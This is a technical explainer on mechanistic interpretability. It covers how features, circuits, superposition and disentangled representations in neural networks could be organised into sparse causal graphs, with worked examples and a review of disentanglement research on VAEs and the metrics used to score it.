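# Causal Graphs over Disentangled Features in Neural Networks

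## Detectors, factors and causal graphs

A causal graph over disentangled features is a proposed description of what a neural network computes. Each node stands for one thing that the network represents, such as a wheel in a photograph, and each arrow for a direct influence of one node on another. If every node has only a few arrows, a person can read the graph piece by piece, checking what activates a node and what that node affects. Such graphs would be useful in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks, because a trained network is a very long list of unlabelled numbers. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared reverse engineering a network to reading a program full of lines like "is_wheel = ???" and "is_car = ???". The connections between the variables make sense only after someone has worked out what the variables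 are.

### Layers, weights and activations

A feedforward network consists of layers of units called neurons. For a given input, each neuron has one number, its activation. The network computes it by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adding the products and a constant (the bias), and passing the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, while the activations change with every input. Activity in an earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. In convolutional networks, which process images, the same neuron repeats at every position in the picture, and the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position.

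Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have an extra component. Each token of text (a word or part of a word) has a vector called the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. The description goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A set of reading notes on that paper, *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), writes one block of a transformer as two additions:

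x₁ = x₀ + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs, computed from x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + m(x₁)

Attention heads move information between tokens, and m is an ordinary feedforward layer. Because layers only add, whatever an early layer writes stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it.

### Features and detectors

The activations of a layer form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the basic units of a network are features, and that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Sometimes the direction is a single neuron. A detector is the neuron or direction that becomes active when its feature is present.

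Olah and colleagues tested in several ways whether certain neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves rather than something that merely accompanies them. They adjusted an image step by step to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, and the resulting image showed curves. The photographs that activated the neuron most contained curves at the expected angle. When they rotated those photographs, the neuron's activation gradually fell and the detector for the next angle became active. They also set the weights of a small network by hand, using their account of how curve detection works, and it behaved much like the original. As they acknowledged, these tests don't rule out that the neuron also responds to something else on rare occasions, but they are good evidence about what it mostly does. Olah estimated in the talk that his team understood only about 3,000 of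 the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, though coverage was near 80% in the early layers.

A car detector in the middle-to-late layers of InceptionV1 is the best example of what a graph of features might look like. Its main inputs are three detectors in the previous layer, for windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights follow the layout of a car, so windows excite the car detector when they appear at the top of its field of view, and wheels excite it when they appear at the bottom. Olah and colleagues call a subgraph like this a circuit, with features as the nodes and the network's weights on the arrows.

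### Factors of variation

A feature is part of the network, and it may or may not correspond to something in the world that produced the data. The vocabulary for describing that correspondence comes from research on representation learning. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) pointed out in *Representation Learning* that an image results from the interaction of light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of their surfaces. No pixel depends on the lighting alone or the shape alone. For example, a shadow can create what looks like the edge of an object where there is none.

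Lighting, shape and material are factors of variation. In *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio (2013) conceded that it is not obvious what should count as an underlying factor, but suggested that factors are things one could change without changing the others. He defined a disentangled representation as one from which a simple transformation, such as a linear one, can recover the factors, ideally using only a few elements of the representation.

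Definitions of disentanglement differ in whether each factor must have its own coordinate. Suppose a scene varies only in an object's colour and size, each given as a number. The representation (colour, size) is disentangled under any definition. The representation (colour + size, colour − size) contains the same information, and a linear map still recovers both factors, but reading off the colour takes both coordinates. A causal graph needs the stricter version, with separate factors on separate coordinates, because each coordinate will become a node.

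Disentangling also differs from invariance. An invariant representation of dogs discards the direction the dog is facing, while a disentangled one keeps the direction but stores it separately from the dog. Bengio and colleagues preferred to keep as much information as practical, because it is hard to know in advance which factors a later task will need. InceptionV1 does some of both. Olah and colleagues found that it has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. These pathways run through several layers and inhibit each other, then merge into detectors that respond to either direction.

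Features don't always match factors. For example, InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, which seems to help in finding the boundaries of objects against a blurred background. Few people would include this contrast in a list of the factors behind a photograph.

### The car detector as a causal model

A structural causal model gives the arrows an exact meaning. By the definition in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024), it has a set of variables, a set of outside inputs with a probability distribution over them, and a function for each variable. The function computes the variable from its parents, which are the nodes with an arrow pointing directly into it, and from any outside inputs:

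Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

For the car circuit, the photograph is the outside input that sets the window, wheel and body detectors. Those three are the parents of the car detector. With made-up weights, and leaving out the positions, its function might be:

car = ReLU(0.5 × window + 0.5 × body + 1.0 × wheel − 0.8)

An adjacency matrix is a table that stores the same graph, with a 1 wherever an arrow runs from the row's node to the column's node.

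| From \ to | window | wheel | body | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| window | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| wheel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| body | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nodes appear in the order the network computes them, so every 1 lies above the diagonal. The graph is therefore acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to its start. An acyclic graph with four nodes can have at most six arrows, and this one has three.

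Replacing each 1 with the weight on that arrow lets us calculate effects between nodes several arrows apart. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) explains that in a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of its weights, and the total effect of one node on another is the sum of these products over all paths between them. If the car detector fed a "taxi" output with weight 2, the wheel detector would affect that output by 1.0 × 2 = 2 per unit. The calculation fails with ReLU when the car detector's total input is well below zero, because a small change in the wheel detector then has no effect.

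An intervention sets a node to a chosen value, whatever its parents are doing, and lets everything downstream recompute. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write this with Pearl's "do" notation and measure the importance of a node z by its indirect effect on some output m:

indirect effect = m(z at its natural value) − m(do(z = another value))

In a photograph where the window, body and wheel detectors all have activation 1, the car detector has activation 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. Setting the wheel detector to zero lowers this to 0.2, so the indirect effect is 1.0. This is an ablation, an intervention that removes a node's information. Another common ablation replaces the activation with its average over many inputs. If the wheel detector's average activation is 0.1, the car detector falls to 0.3 and the effect is 0.9.

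Comparing photographs without intervening would give a different answer. Most photographs in which the wheel detector is inactive contain no car, so the windows and body are missing too and the car detector reads zero. The whole drop of 1.2 would then appear to come from the wheels. Interventions also show which way an arrow points, since forcing the car detector to zero leaves the wheel detector unchanged. Olah described a real intervention in his talk. When his team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network began to misclassify animals facing right.

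### Every feedforward network is already acyclic

A feedforward network is a directed acyclic graph by construction. Each neuron is a node, and each nonzero weight is an arrow from an earlier layer to a later one. Mueller and colleagues point out that one can treat a network's computation graph as its full causal graph. However, this graph is too large to read. Two adjacent, fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons have a million arrows between them, and each neuron in the later layer has 1,000 parents. Residual streams add more dependencies, because a layer that reads the running sum may depend on anything that any earlier layer has written.

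So the graph is automatically acyclic. The more ambitious requirements are that every node mean one thing and have few arrows, which would make it practical to check a node by hand. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) gives a formal version of such a graph, the feature circuit, in which each feature depends only on some subset of the features in the previous layer. In its simplest example, the first layer computes ANDs of pairs of inputs, so each AND node has two parents however many inputs there are, and the second layer computes a single OR over the results.

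Text generation looks like an exception. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, a sampling step picks one, and that token goes back in as input. Drawn as one diagram, this is a loop. It goes away once every step has its own copy of the nodes. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the i-th token as

wᵢ = Sample(P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), rᵢ)

where rᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The seventh token has the six before it as parents and its own random number as an outside input, and no token depends on a later one. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a model of this kind to intervene on text: change the sequence at some step, keep the random numbers for the later steps as they were, and generate the rest again. Any difference in the continuation then comes from the change and not from the luck of the draw. Unrolling does make the graph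 much bigger, however. A feature for past tense becomes one node per token, so a text of a thousand tokens has a thousand copies of it.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons often make poor nodes for a causal graph because many of them stand for more than one thing. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no common property that would explain the mixture. They call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be considered one at a time.

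The network forms a neuron that responds cleanly to cars, then in the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can usually distinguish the two.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then recover the list. Each feature gets a direction in the smaller space. To read a feature back, the network measures how far the stored vector points along that feature's direction, and applies ReLU. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement in a plane is an equilateral triangle:

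feature A = (1, 0), feature B = (−0.5, 0.87), feature C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, with value 1, the stored vector is (1, 0). The readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If A and B are both present, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each reads as 0.5 when it should read as 1. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. Elhage and colleagues call such errors "interference".

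Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 0.03% of inputs. If each is present half the time, two or more occur together on half of all inputs. Networks trained to represent 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions stored only the top five when features were nearly always present, and stored more as the features became rarer. A purely linear network never stored more than five, because without ReLU the readings of −0.5 remain as errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

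The triangle also produces polysemantic neurons. If the two axes are neurons, the horizontal one takes the value 1 for A and −0.5 for B and for C, so it responds to all three. But polysemanticity and superposition are different, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains at length. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one explanation of it. Two features stored in two dimensions along (1, 1) and (1, −1) make both neurons polysemantic, but there are no more features than dimensions, and the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. Rotating the axes would give each of these two features its own axis, which no rotation can do for three features in a plane.

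Elhage and colleagues thought the neat geometry in their toy networks might be partly peculiar to those networks. Their broader hypothesis is that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones in which every feature has its own neuron. If that is right, the larger network may have a readable graph even where the actual neurons respond to a mix of features, but the graph's nodes will be directions that researchers must first find. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that earlier work with sparse autoencoders had found curve detectors in InceptionV1 that were missing from the neuron-by-neuron account.

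## Why separate factors and few connections help

Nobody can check a neural network by trying every input. Even a picture of 1,000 black-or-white pixels can take 2^1000 forms. Programmers who reverse engineer software have the same problem, and they get around it by reading the code, which is long but finite. Olah argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that a network's parameters are also a finite description, if people can learn to read them. Separate factors and few connections would make them much easier to read.

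### Fewer arrows and smaller tables

Two layers of 1,000 features have a million possible arrows between them. If each later feature has only five parents, the graph has 5,000 arrows. At a minute per arrow, examining them would take about two working weeks instead of about eight working years.

The saving is far greater for the rules that combine the parents. Suppose every feature is either present or absent. A rule with five parents has 2^5 = 32 cases to check, and a rule with a thousand parents has 2^1000. This comparison is a worst case, because a neuron can't follow just any rule. It adds up weighted inputs, so a thousand weights and a bias specify it completely. But it is hard to look at a thousand weights and see which combinations of inputs will activate the neuron. With a few parents, one can write all the combinations down. Here they are for the car detector of the previous section,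 with the same made-up weights (0.5 for windows, 0.5 for the body, 1.0 for wheels and a bias of −0.8):

| Window | Body | Wheel | Car detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

The fifth row shows that wheels alone activate the detector weakly, so a photograph of a bicycle probably would too.

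A feature with few parents can still depend on a lot of the input. If every feature has five parents in the previous layer, one feature can depend on up to 25 features two layers back and up to 3,125 five layers back. The dependence is spread over steps that a person can check one at a time.

### The same layer in different coordinates

Counting arrows only makes sense once the nodes are settled, because the number of arrows depends on the coordinates. Take a layer that represents two factors, an object's colour x and its size y. In the next layer, detector A reads only the colour and detector B only the size:

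A = 2x, B = 3y

Now suppose that researchers describe the first layer by the mixed coordinates p = x + y and q = x − y. Since x = (p + q)/2 and y = (p − q)/2, the same two detectors become

A = p + q, B = 1.5p − 1.5q

| | x | y | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Suppose 1,000 factors each feed one detector, so the weight matrix is diagonal and the causal graph has 1,000 arrows. Mixing the factors thoroughly enough makes every entry in the matrix nonzero, so the graph has 1,000,000 arrows, even though the network computes exactly what it did before.

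Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 1*, gives the general form. If a vector of activations is a matrix W of feature directions times a list A of feature values, then for any invertible matrix R,

WA = (WR)(R⁻¹A)

The right-hand side describes the same activations with different features. Song prefers one description to the endless alternatives because it is sparse. Whether sparsity picks out the right description is a separate question, which research on disentanglement has studied at length. The network's design sometimes helps narrow the choice. Olah points out that functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, which often encourages features to line up with neurons, much as a processor that works on bytes encourages programmers to store data in bytes.

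A sparse graph can also have the wrong nodes. If both weights in the example were 2, and someone mixed the detectors as well, the result would be A + B = 2p and A − B = 2q. This graph has only two arrows, but each of its nodes combines colour with size. A graph with separate factors can also have many arrows, since a detector could need a thousand of them. A readable graph needs both separate factors and few arrows.

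In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to find better coordinates for trained networks. Working backwards from the output, they dropped directions in each layer that hardly varied or had no effect on the next layer. They then used the next layer's gradients to rotate the rest, hoping each direction would affect as few later ones as possible. They compared this method with principal component analysis, which chooses directions by how much the activations vary along them. They counted how many interactions a network needed by removing the weakest until its performance dropped.

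The method worked on small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of little photographs in ten classes. In every layer of all five networks, the new coordinates needed fewer arrows than the principal components. In each layer, a single direction captured almost all of the distinction between animals and vehicles, which the principal components spread over several directions. When Bushnaq and colleagues set that direction to its average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had interpreted it correctly.

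The method had mixed results on networks that add numbers and poor results on the language model GPT2-small, where the interactions stayed relatively dense and most directions were hard to interpret. But the method allows no more features than dimensions, so it can't undo superposition. It may have failed on GPT2-small because it found the wrong features, not because the model's computation is dense.

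### What a readable graph would allow

Olah argues that people can consider a weight on its own once they know which two features it connects. He considers this more important than modularity, the division of a network into large parts that mostly work separately. A program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables is much harder to understand than even a program written as one giant function.

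Separate factors also make interventions predictable. Let the colour be 3 and the size 1, so that A = 6 and B = 3. Setting the colour to zero takes A to 0 and leaves B at 3. In the mixed coordinates, the same object has p = 4 and q = 2, and setting p to zero changes both detectors, to A = 2 and B = −3. This is the same as giving the object a colour of 1 and a size of −1. No object has a negative size, so we may learn little from the network's response about how it normally works.

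When features overlap, as they do in superposition, editing one behaviour can disturb others. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) penalised overlap between the features they extracted from a language model, pushing the directions towards right angles. They proved an upper limit on how far interference can spread, which depends on how much the directions overlap. In experiments on concepts used in mathematical reasoning, the penalty made interventions more isolated while preserving the model's performance.

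Having few arrows also helps, because an edit can affect only the nodes downstream of it. If each feature feeds five others, a change could still reach thousands of features within five layers, but the graph would at least show where to look for side effects.

Perhaps the most valuable benefit is predicting what a network will do on untried inputs. Current methods often fail at this. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes (simple classifiers trained to read a concept from activations) that fail on new kinds of data. They argue that success on the original examples can't rule out other internal explanations, some of which predict different behavior on other inputs. A correct graph would rule them out, but a graph that merely fits the original examples could also fail on new ones.

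### Independent mechanisms

Research on causality offers a similar argument about the world. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, illustrate it with the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. Altitude affects temperature, so it is natural to write their joint distribution as

P(altitude) × P(temperature | altitude)

Austria and Switzerland have stations at different heights, so the first term differs between them. The second should be nearly the same, because the same physics makes high places cold in both countries. One could equally well write

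P(temperature) × P(altitude | temperature)

Modeling temperature first and then altitude given temperature is just as accurate within one country. But the altitude that a given temperature suggests depends on how many stations there are at each height. This differs between countries, so both the distribution of temperature and the distribution of altitude given temperature change at the border. Schölkopf and colleagues call this factorization entangled, and the one that models altitude first causal, or disentangled.

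The principle of independent causal mechanisms generalises the example. A mechanism is the conditional distribution of a variable given its causes, such as P(temperature | altitude). According to the principle, changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. Schölkopf and colleagues derive from this the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which is that small changes in a distribution tend to affect only a few mechanisms.

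Their picture of a finger and a cube shows why the choice of variables matters here too. When the finger moves, the cube falls, which changes the positions of two objects but affects pixels across much of the image. A change of lighting could alter every pixel. Bengio had similarly observed in 2013 that in sequences of real-world data, only a small proportion of the factors typically change from one moment to the next. He expected that a learner with disentangled representations could update only the relevant parts of its model. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) describes the opposite case, in which a model with a non-causal factorisation needs retraining as a whole.

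Variables can be correlated even when the mechanisms that produce them are independent, as with altitude and temperature. Forks and knives tend to appear together, but a person can remove the fork and leave the knife, so a good representation should represent them separately. Much research on disentanglement has looked for statistically independent factors. Schölkopf and colleagues regard this as the special case where the causal graph has no arrows.

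The principle is more useful for deciding which factors in the data to look for than for analyzing a network's neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that a network is itself a structural causal model, so the principle can be applied to its neurons directly. The first half then holds automatically, however hard the neurons are to interpret, because overwriting one neuron leaves the rules for all the others unchanged. The second half is doubtful, because training adjusts all the weights together, and knowing some of them may well reveal something about the rest.

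### The world's graph and the network's graph

Two causal graphs are easy to confuse here. One connects the causes in the world that produced the data, and the other connects the features the network computes. In InceptionV1, the wheel detector feeds the car detector, but in the world the arrow runs from car to wheel, because the wheel is in the photograph as a result of the car being there. The network therefore predicts a cause from its effect, which Schölkopf and colleagues call anticausal prediction.

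A graph for inferring causes from their effects can need more arrows than the graph of how those causes act in the world. Suppose the brightness of a wall in a photograph depends on the lamp and the paint, which are independent of each other. The world's graph has two arrows, from lamp to brightness and from paint to brightness. But when someone works backwards from the photograph, their estimate of the paint depends on their estimate of the lamp. If the wall looks bright and the lamp is weak, the paint is probably pale. The reversed graph therefore needs a third arrow, between the estimates of lamp and paint.

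*Faithful Inversion of Generative Models for Effective Amortized Inference* (Webb, Goliński and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for networks that estimate the probabilities of hidden causes. It shows that simple ways of reversing a graph can leave out arrows that the correct answer requires, and that extra capacity can't fix this. Connecting every pair of variables avoids the error but ignores the structure of the original graph. The paper's algorithm adds only the arrows that the reversed graph needs. The result shows that a network can need more connections than the sparse causal graph it reverses, although an ordinary classifier doesn't have to represent all these probabilities.

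A network's parts may also work without resembling anything in the world. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a visual system that compensates for changes in lighting by adjusting its sensitivity. This mechanism's role corresponds to that of the sun and clouds, but it works nothing like them.

The graphs are linked in theory, however. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which performs well under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The theorem holds for almost all tasks in which the agent's decisions don't affect what it is judging, such as classification, and the model becomes exact as the agent's decisions become optimal.

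The proof reconstructs the world's graph from the agent's choices under many different interventions. It does not use the agent's internals, so it does not show that the graph's variables have their own neurons or directions. The result also depends on the demand for robustness. *General agents contain world models* (2025) finds that an agent can generalise to new tasks without knowing how variables that occur at the same moment affect one another. A researcher who knows the world's graph can make good guesses about what to look for in a network, but still has to examine the network to find its own graph.

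### Computations that need many inputs

Some computations seem to need all their inputs at once. GPT2-small repeatedly rescales its activations according to their variance. When Bushnaq and colleagues drew the variance as a node, it had an arrow from every incoming feature and an arrow to every feature that came out of the rescaling. No change of coordinates would make this step sparse, because the variance depends on all the incoming features.

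One reply is to break such steps into smaller ones. For example, adding the squares of 1,000 numbers takes 1,000 squarings and 999 additions, each with at most two inputs, and the additions fit into ten layers. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be broken up in this way. Such a function is "compositionally sparse", meaning that it is composed of simpler functions that each depend on a small, constant number of variables. The number of these simpler functions grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. The proof turns the program into a circuit of logic gates, and *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) notes that two inputs per gate are enough.

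Networks that use this structure may need far fewer parameters. Danhofer and colleagues cite a result that a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^−d parameters to approximate a compositionally sparse function of d inputs with error ε. A deep network that copies the function's graph needs on the order of dε^−2. With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the first network may need ten billion parameters and the second a thousand.

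The theorem only shows that some sparse graph exists. The trained network may compute the function differently, as GPT2-small does when it computes the variance in one step. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) points out that several graphs can represent the same function, so inputs and outputs alone may not be enough to tell which one the network uses. The function may also be hard to learn. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, no efficient method can learn every function of this kind from examples, although many important families are learnable. Finally, the small steps may mean nothing to a reader, since a valid circuit node such as "the sum of the first eight squares" is hardly a concept.

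A better reply, at least for the variance, is that a node with many parents can still be easy to understand if its rule is simple. For example, we can understand an average of 1000 binary inputs without a table of 2^1000 cases. The objection is more serious for a node with a thousand parents whose weights are unrelated.

### Features that people don't recognise

A network may separate the data into factors that nobody has a word for. Olah is dissatisfied with defining features as meaningful properties that people can describe, because that excludes features humans don't understand. Counting every function of the input as a feature would be too broad, since it would include a "car and cat detector", which looks like an arbitrary mixture. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation can be divided, but admits that this is fuzzy. One suggested refinement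 is that a feature is whatever the network would ideally give its own neuron if it had enough neurons.

On this view, a feature can be separate without being familiar, and much of the case for a sparse graph still applies to unfamiliar features. A person can set an unnamed node to zero and see what changes. If its five parents are all familiar, they largely describe it. Joshi and colleagues expect researchers will sometimes have to coin new words, and they cite work in which concepts extracted from a machine helped chess grandmasters improve. They also warn that people tend to project familiar concepts onto unfamiliar structure. A node with a plausible label may therefore be more misleading than one without a label.

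## What disentanglement research found about recovering factors

Checking whether a method recovers the right factors requires knowing what they are, so disentanglement researchers mostly made their own data. They chose a few factors, such as an object's colour, size and position, rendered thousands of images from them, and tested whether an algorithm could recover the factors from the images alone. A generator g turns factors z into an observation x = g(z), and the algorithm is given many values of x but none of z. The factors are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them uniquely, up to harmless changes such as relabelling and rescaling.

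### The variational autoencoder and β-VAE

For several years the usual tool was the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). It consists of two networks. The encoder reads an image and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of a small number of coordinates. The VAE then draws a random value for each coordinate from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the image from these values. Training maximises

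E[log p(x | z)] − D_KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the log probability that the decoder gives to the original image, averaged over the random draws, so it rewards good reconstruction. In the second term, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for this image, and p(z) is a fixed distribution called the prior, normally a set of independent standard normal variables. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far the two distributions are apart. For each coordinate it comes to

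½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case the coordinate carries no information about the image. A coordinate with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a penalty of 0.82. Every coordinate that carries information is therefore penalized, and the penalty grows with its precision.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the second term by a number β:

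E[log p(x | z)] − β × D_KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues expected a larger β to make the model encode data more efficiently and, because the prior's coordinates are independent, to give each independent factor its own coordinate. On photographs of celebrities, a model with β = 250 had separate coordinates for the direction of the head, the emotion and the hairstyle. An ordinary VAE mixed the direction of the head with emotion, glasses and gender. But reconstructions can lose fine detail when β is high.

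Higgins and colleagues pointed out that independent coordinates don't have to match the factors. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) suggested why they might in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*. They gave a model the true factors behind images of simple white shapes and let it transmit more and more information during training. The model transmitted only position at first, because a shape drawn a few pixels out of place matches the original image poorly. It added size next, then shape and rotation. The encoder can set a different precision for each coordinate, but not for a diagonal direction between two coordinates, so factors that need different precision should end up on separate coordinates. This argument doesn't apply to two factors that matter equally. Horizontal and vertical position took equal shares of the information in the early stages, so the model could have stored position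 along two diagonals just as well.

### Scoring a representation

Researchers at first judged disentanglement mostly by eye, changing one coordinate at a time and looking at the resulting pictures, but they soon began using scores as well. One is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces to work by Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. To compute it, researchers pair each factor with a different coordinate and average the absolute correlations within the pairs, using the pairing that gives the highest average. When nobody knows the true factors, they can compute the MCC between two training runs instead, which tests whether the method finds the same coordinates each time.

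Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three other scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They train a model to predict each factor from the coordinates and record how important each coordinate is to each prediction. A coordinate's disentanglement is 1 minus the entropy of its importances, after scaling them to add up to 1 and with the number of factors as the logarithm's base. It is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall disentanglement score is an average over the coordinates, weighted by their importance. Completeness is the same calculation for each factor across the coordinates, so it falls when several coordinates matter for the same factor. Informativeness is the error in predicting the factors, so lower is better.

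Suppose that colour and size are independent, each with variance 1, and a representation has the coordinates a = 2 × colour + size and b = colour + 2 × size. The correlation between a and colour is 2/√5 = 0.89. Colour equals (2a − b)/3, so a is twice as important as b for recovering it.

| Coordinate | Correlation with colour | Correlation with size | Importance for colour | Importance for size |
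|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| b | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The best pairing is a with colour and b with size, which gives an MCC of 0.89. The entropy of each row of importances is 0.92, so disentanglement is only 0.08, and completeness is also 0.08. The prediction error is zero because a and b together contain all the information about both factors. Both coordinates depend heavily on both factors, so an MCC of 0.89 does not mean that the factors are nearly separate.

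The scores can also mislead in other ways. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, built representations by hand so that they knew how mixed each one was, and found no score that was trustworthy in every setting. Correlated factors raised the MCC of mixed representations to as much as 0.97. In the example above, a correlation of 0.9 between colour and size would raise the MCC from 0.89 to 0.99, although a and b would still be the same mixtures. The disentanglement score stayed perfect when a representation had lost nine of ten factors, because it measures only the coordinates that remain. Even random coordinates can score well if there are enough of them. With m random coordinates and n samples, the MCC is on the order of √(2 ln m / n), or about 0.37 for 1,000 coordinates and 100 samples.

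When Eastwood and Williams applied their scores to images of a teapot in varying colours and positions, the ordinary VAE and β-VAE scored almost the same. Disentanglement was 0.86 for the VAE and 0.90 for β-VAE when random forests predicted the factors, and 0.67 and 0.66 when linear models did. The choice of predictor affected the scores far more than β did. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) later added a score for how easy a representation is to use, based on how powerful a predictor must be to extract the factors.

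### Why images alone are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Two factors are enough to see why. Let colour and size be independent standard normal variables, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

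u = (colour + size)/√2, v = (colour − size)/√2

Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so (u, v) has exactly the same distribution as (colour, size). Now take the generator g that draws images from colour and size, and define another that undoes the rotation first:

g′(u, v) = g((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2)

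Both generators produce the same images with the same probabilities, so an algorithm given only the images can't determine whether they came from colour and size or from u and v. Yet changing colour alone changes both u and v.

The theorem covers any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density, whether or not they are normal. The proof replaces each factor with its percentile, which is uniformly distributed, and then replaces each percentile with the corresponding value of a standard normal variable. It rotates the normal variables with a matrix that has no zero entries, then reverses the two replacements. The rotation is the only step that mixes coordinates, and it makes each new coordinate depend on all the old ones. Infinitely many matrices work, so infinitely many entangled alternatives fit the data perfectly.

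If the generator g can only add up weighted factors, and at most one factor is normal, independent component analysis can recover the factors, because rotating non-normal variables generally makes them dependent. A nonlinear generator can include the conversion to percentiles and back, so independence is no longer enough to recover the factors.

Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice. Real data may have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit. β-VAE's bias toward coordinates with different precision is one assumption about that structure, but whether it leads to the true factors depends on the data.

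### More than 12,000 trained models

To test how well such assumptions worked, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE, on seven image datasets. They used six regularisation strengths (the equivalent of β) for each kind and 50 random seeds for each setting, 12,600 models in total. A random seed fixes the random parts of training, such as the starting weights.

The kind of VAE explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. The kind of VAE and the regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Runs with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than runs with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

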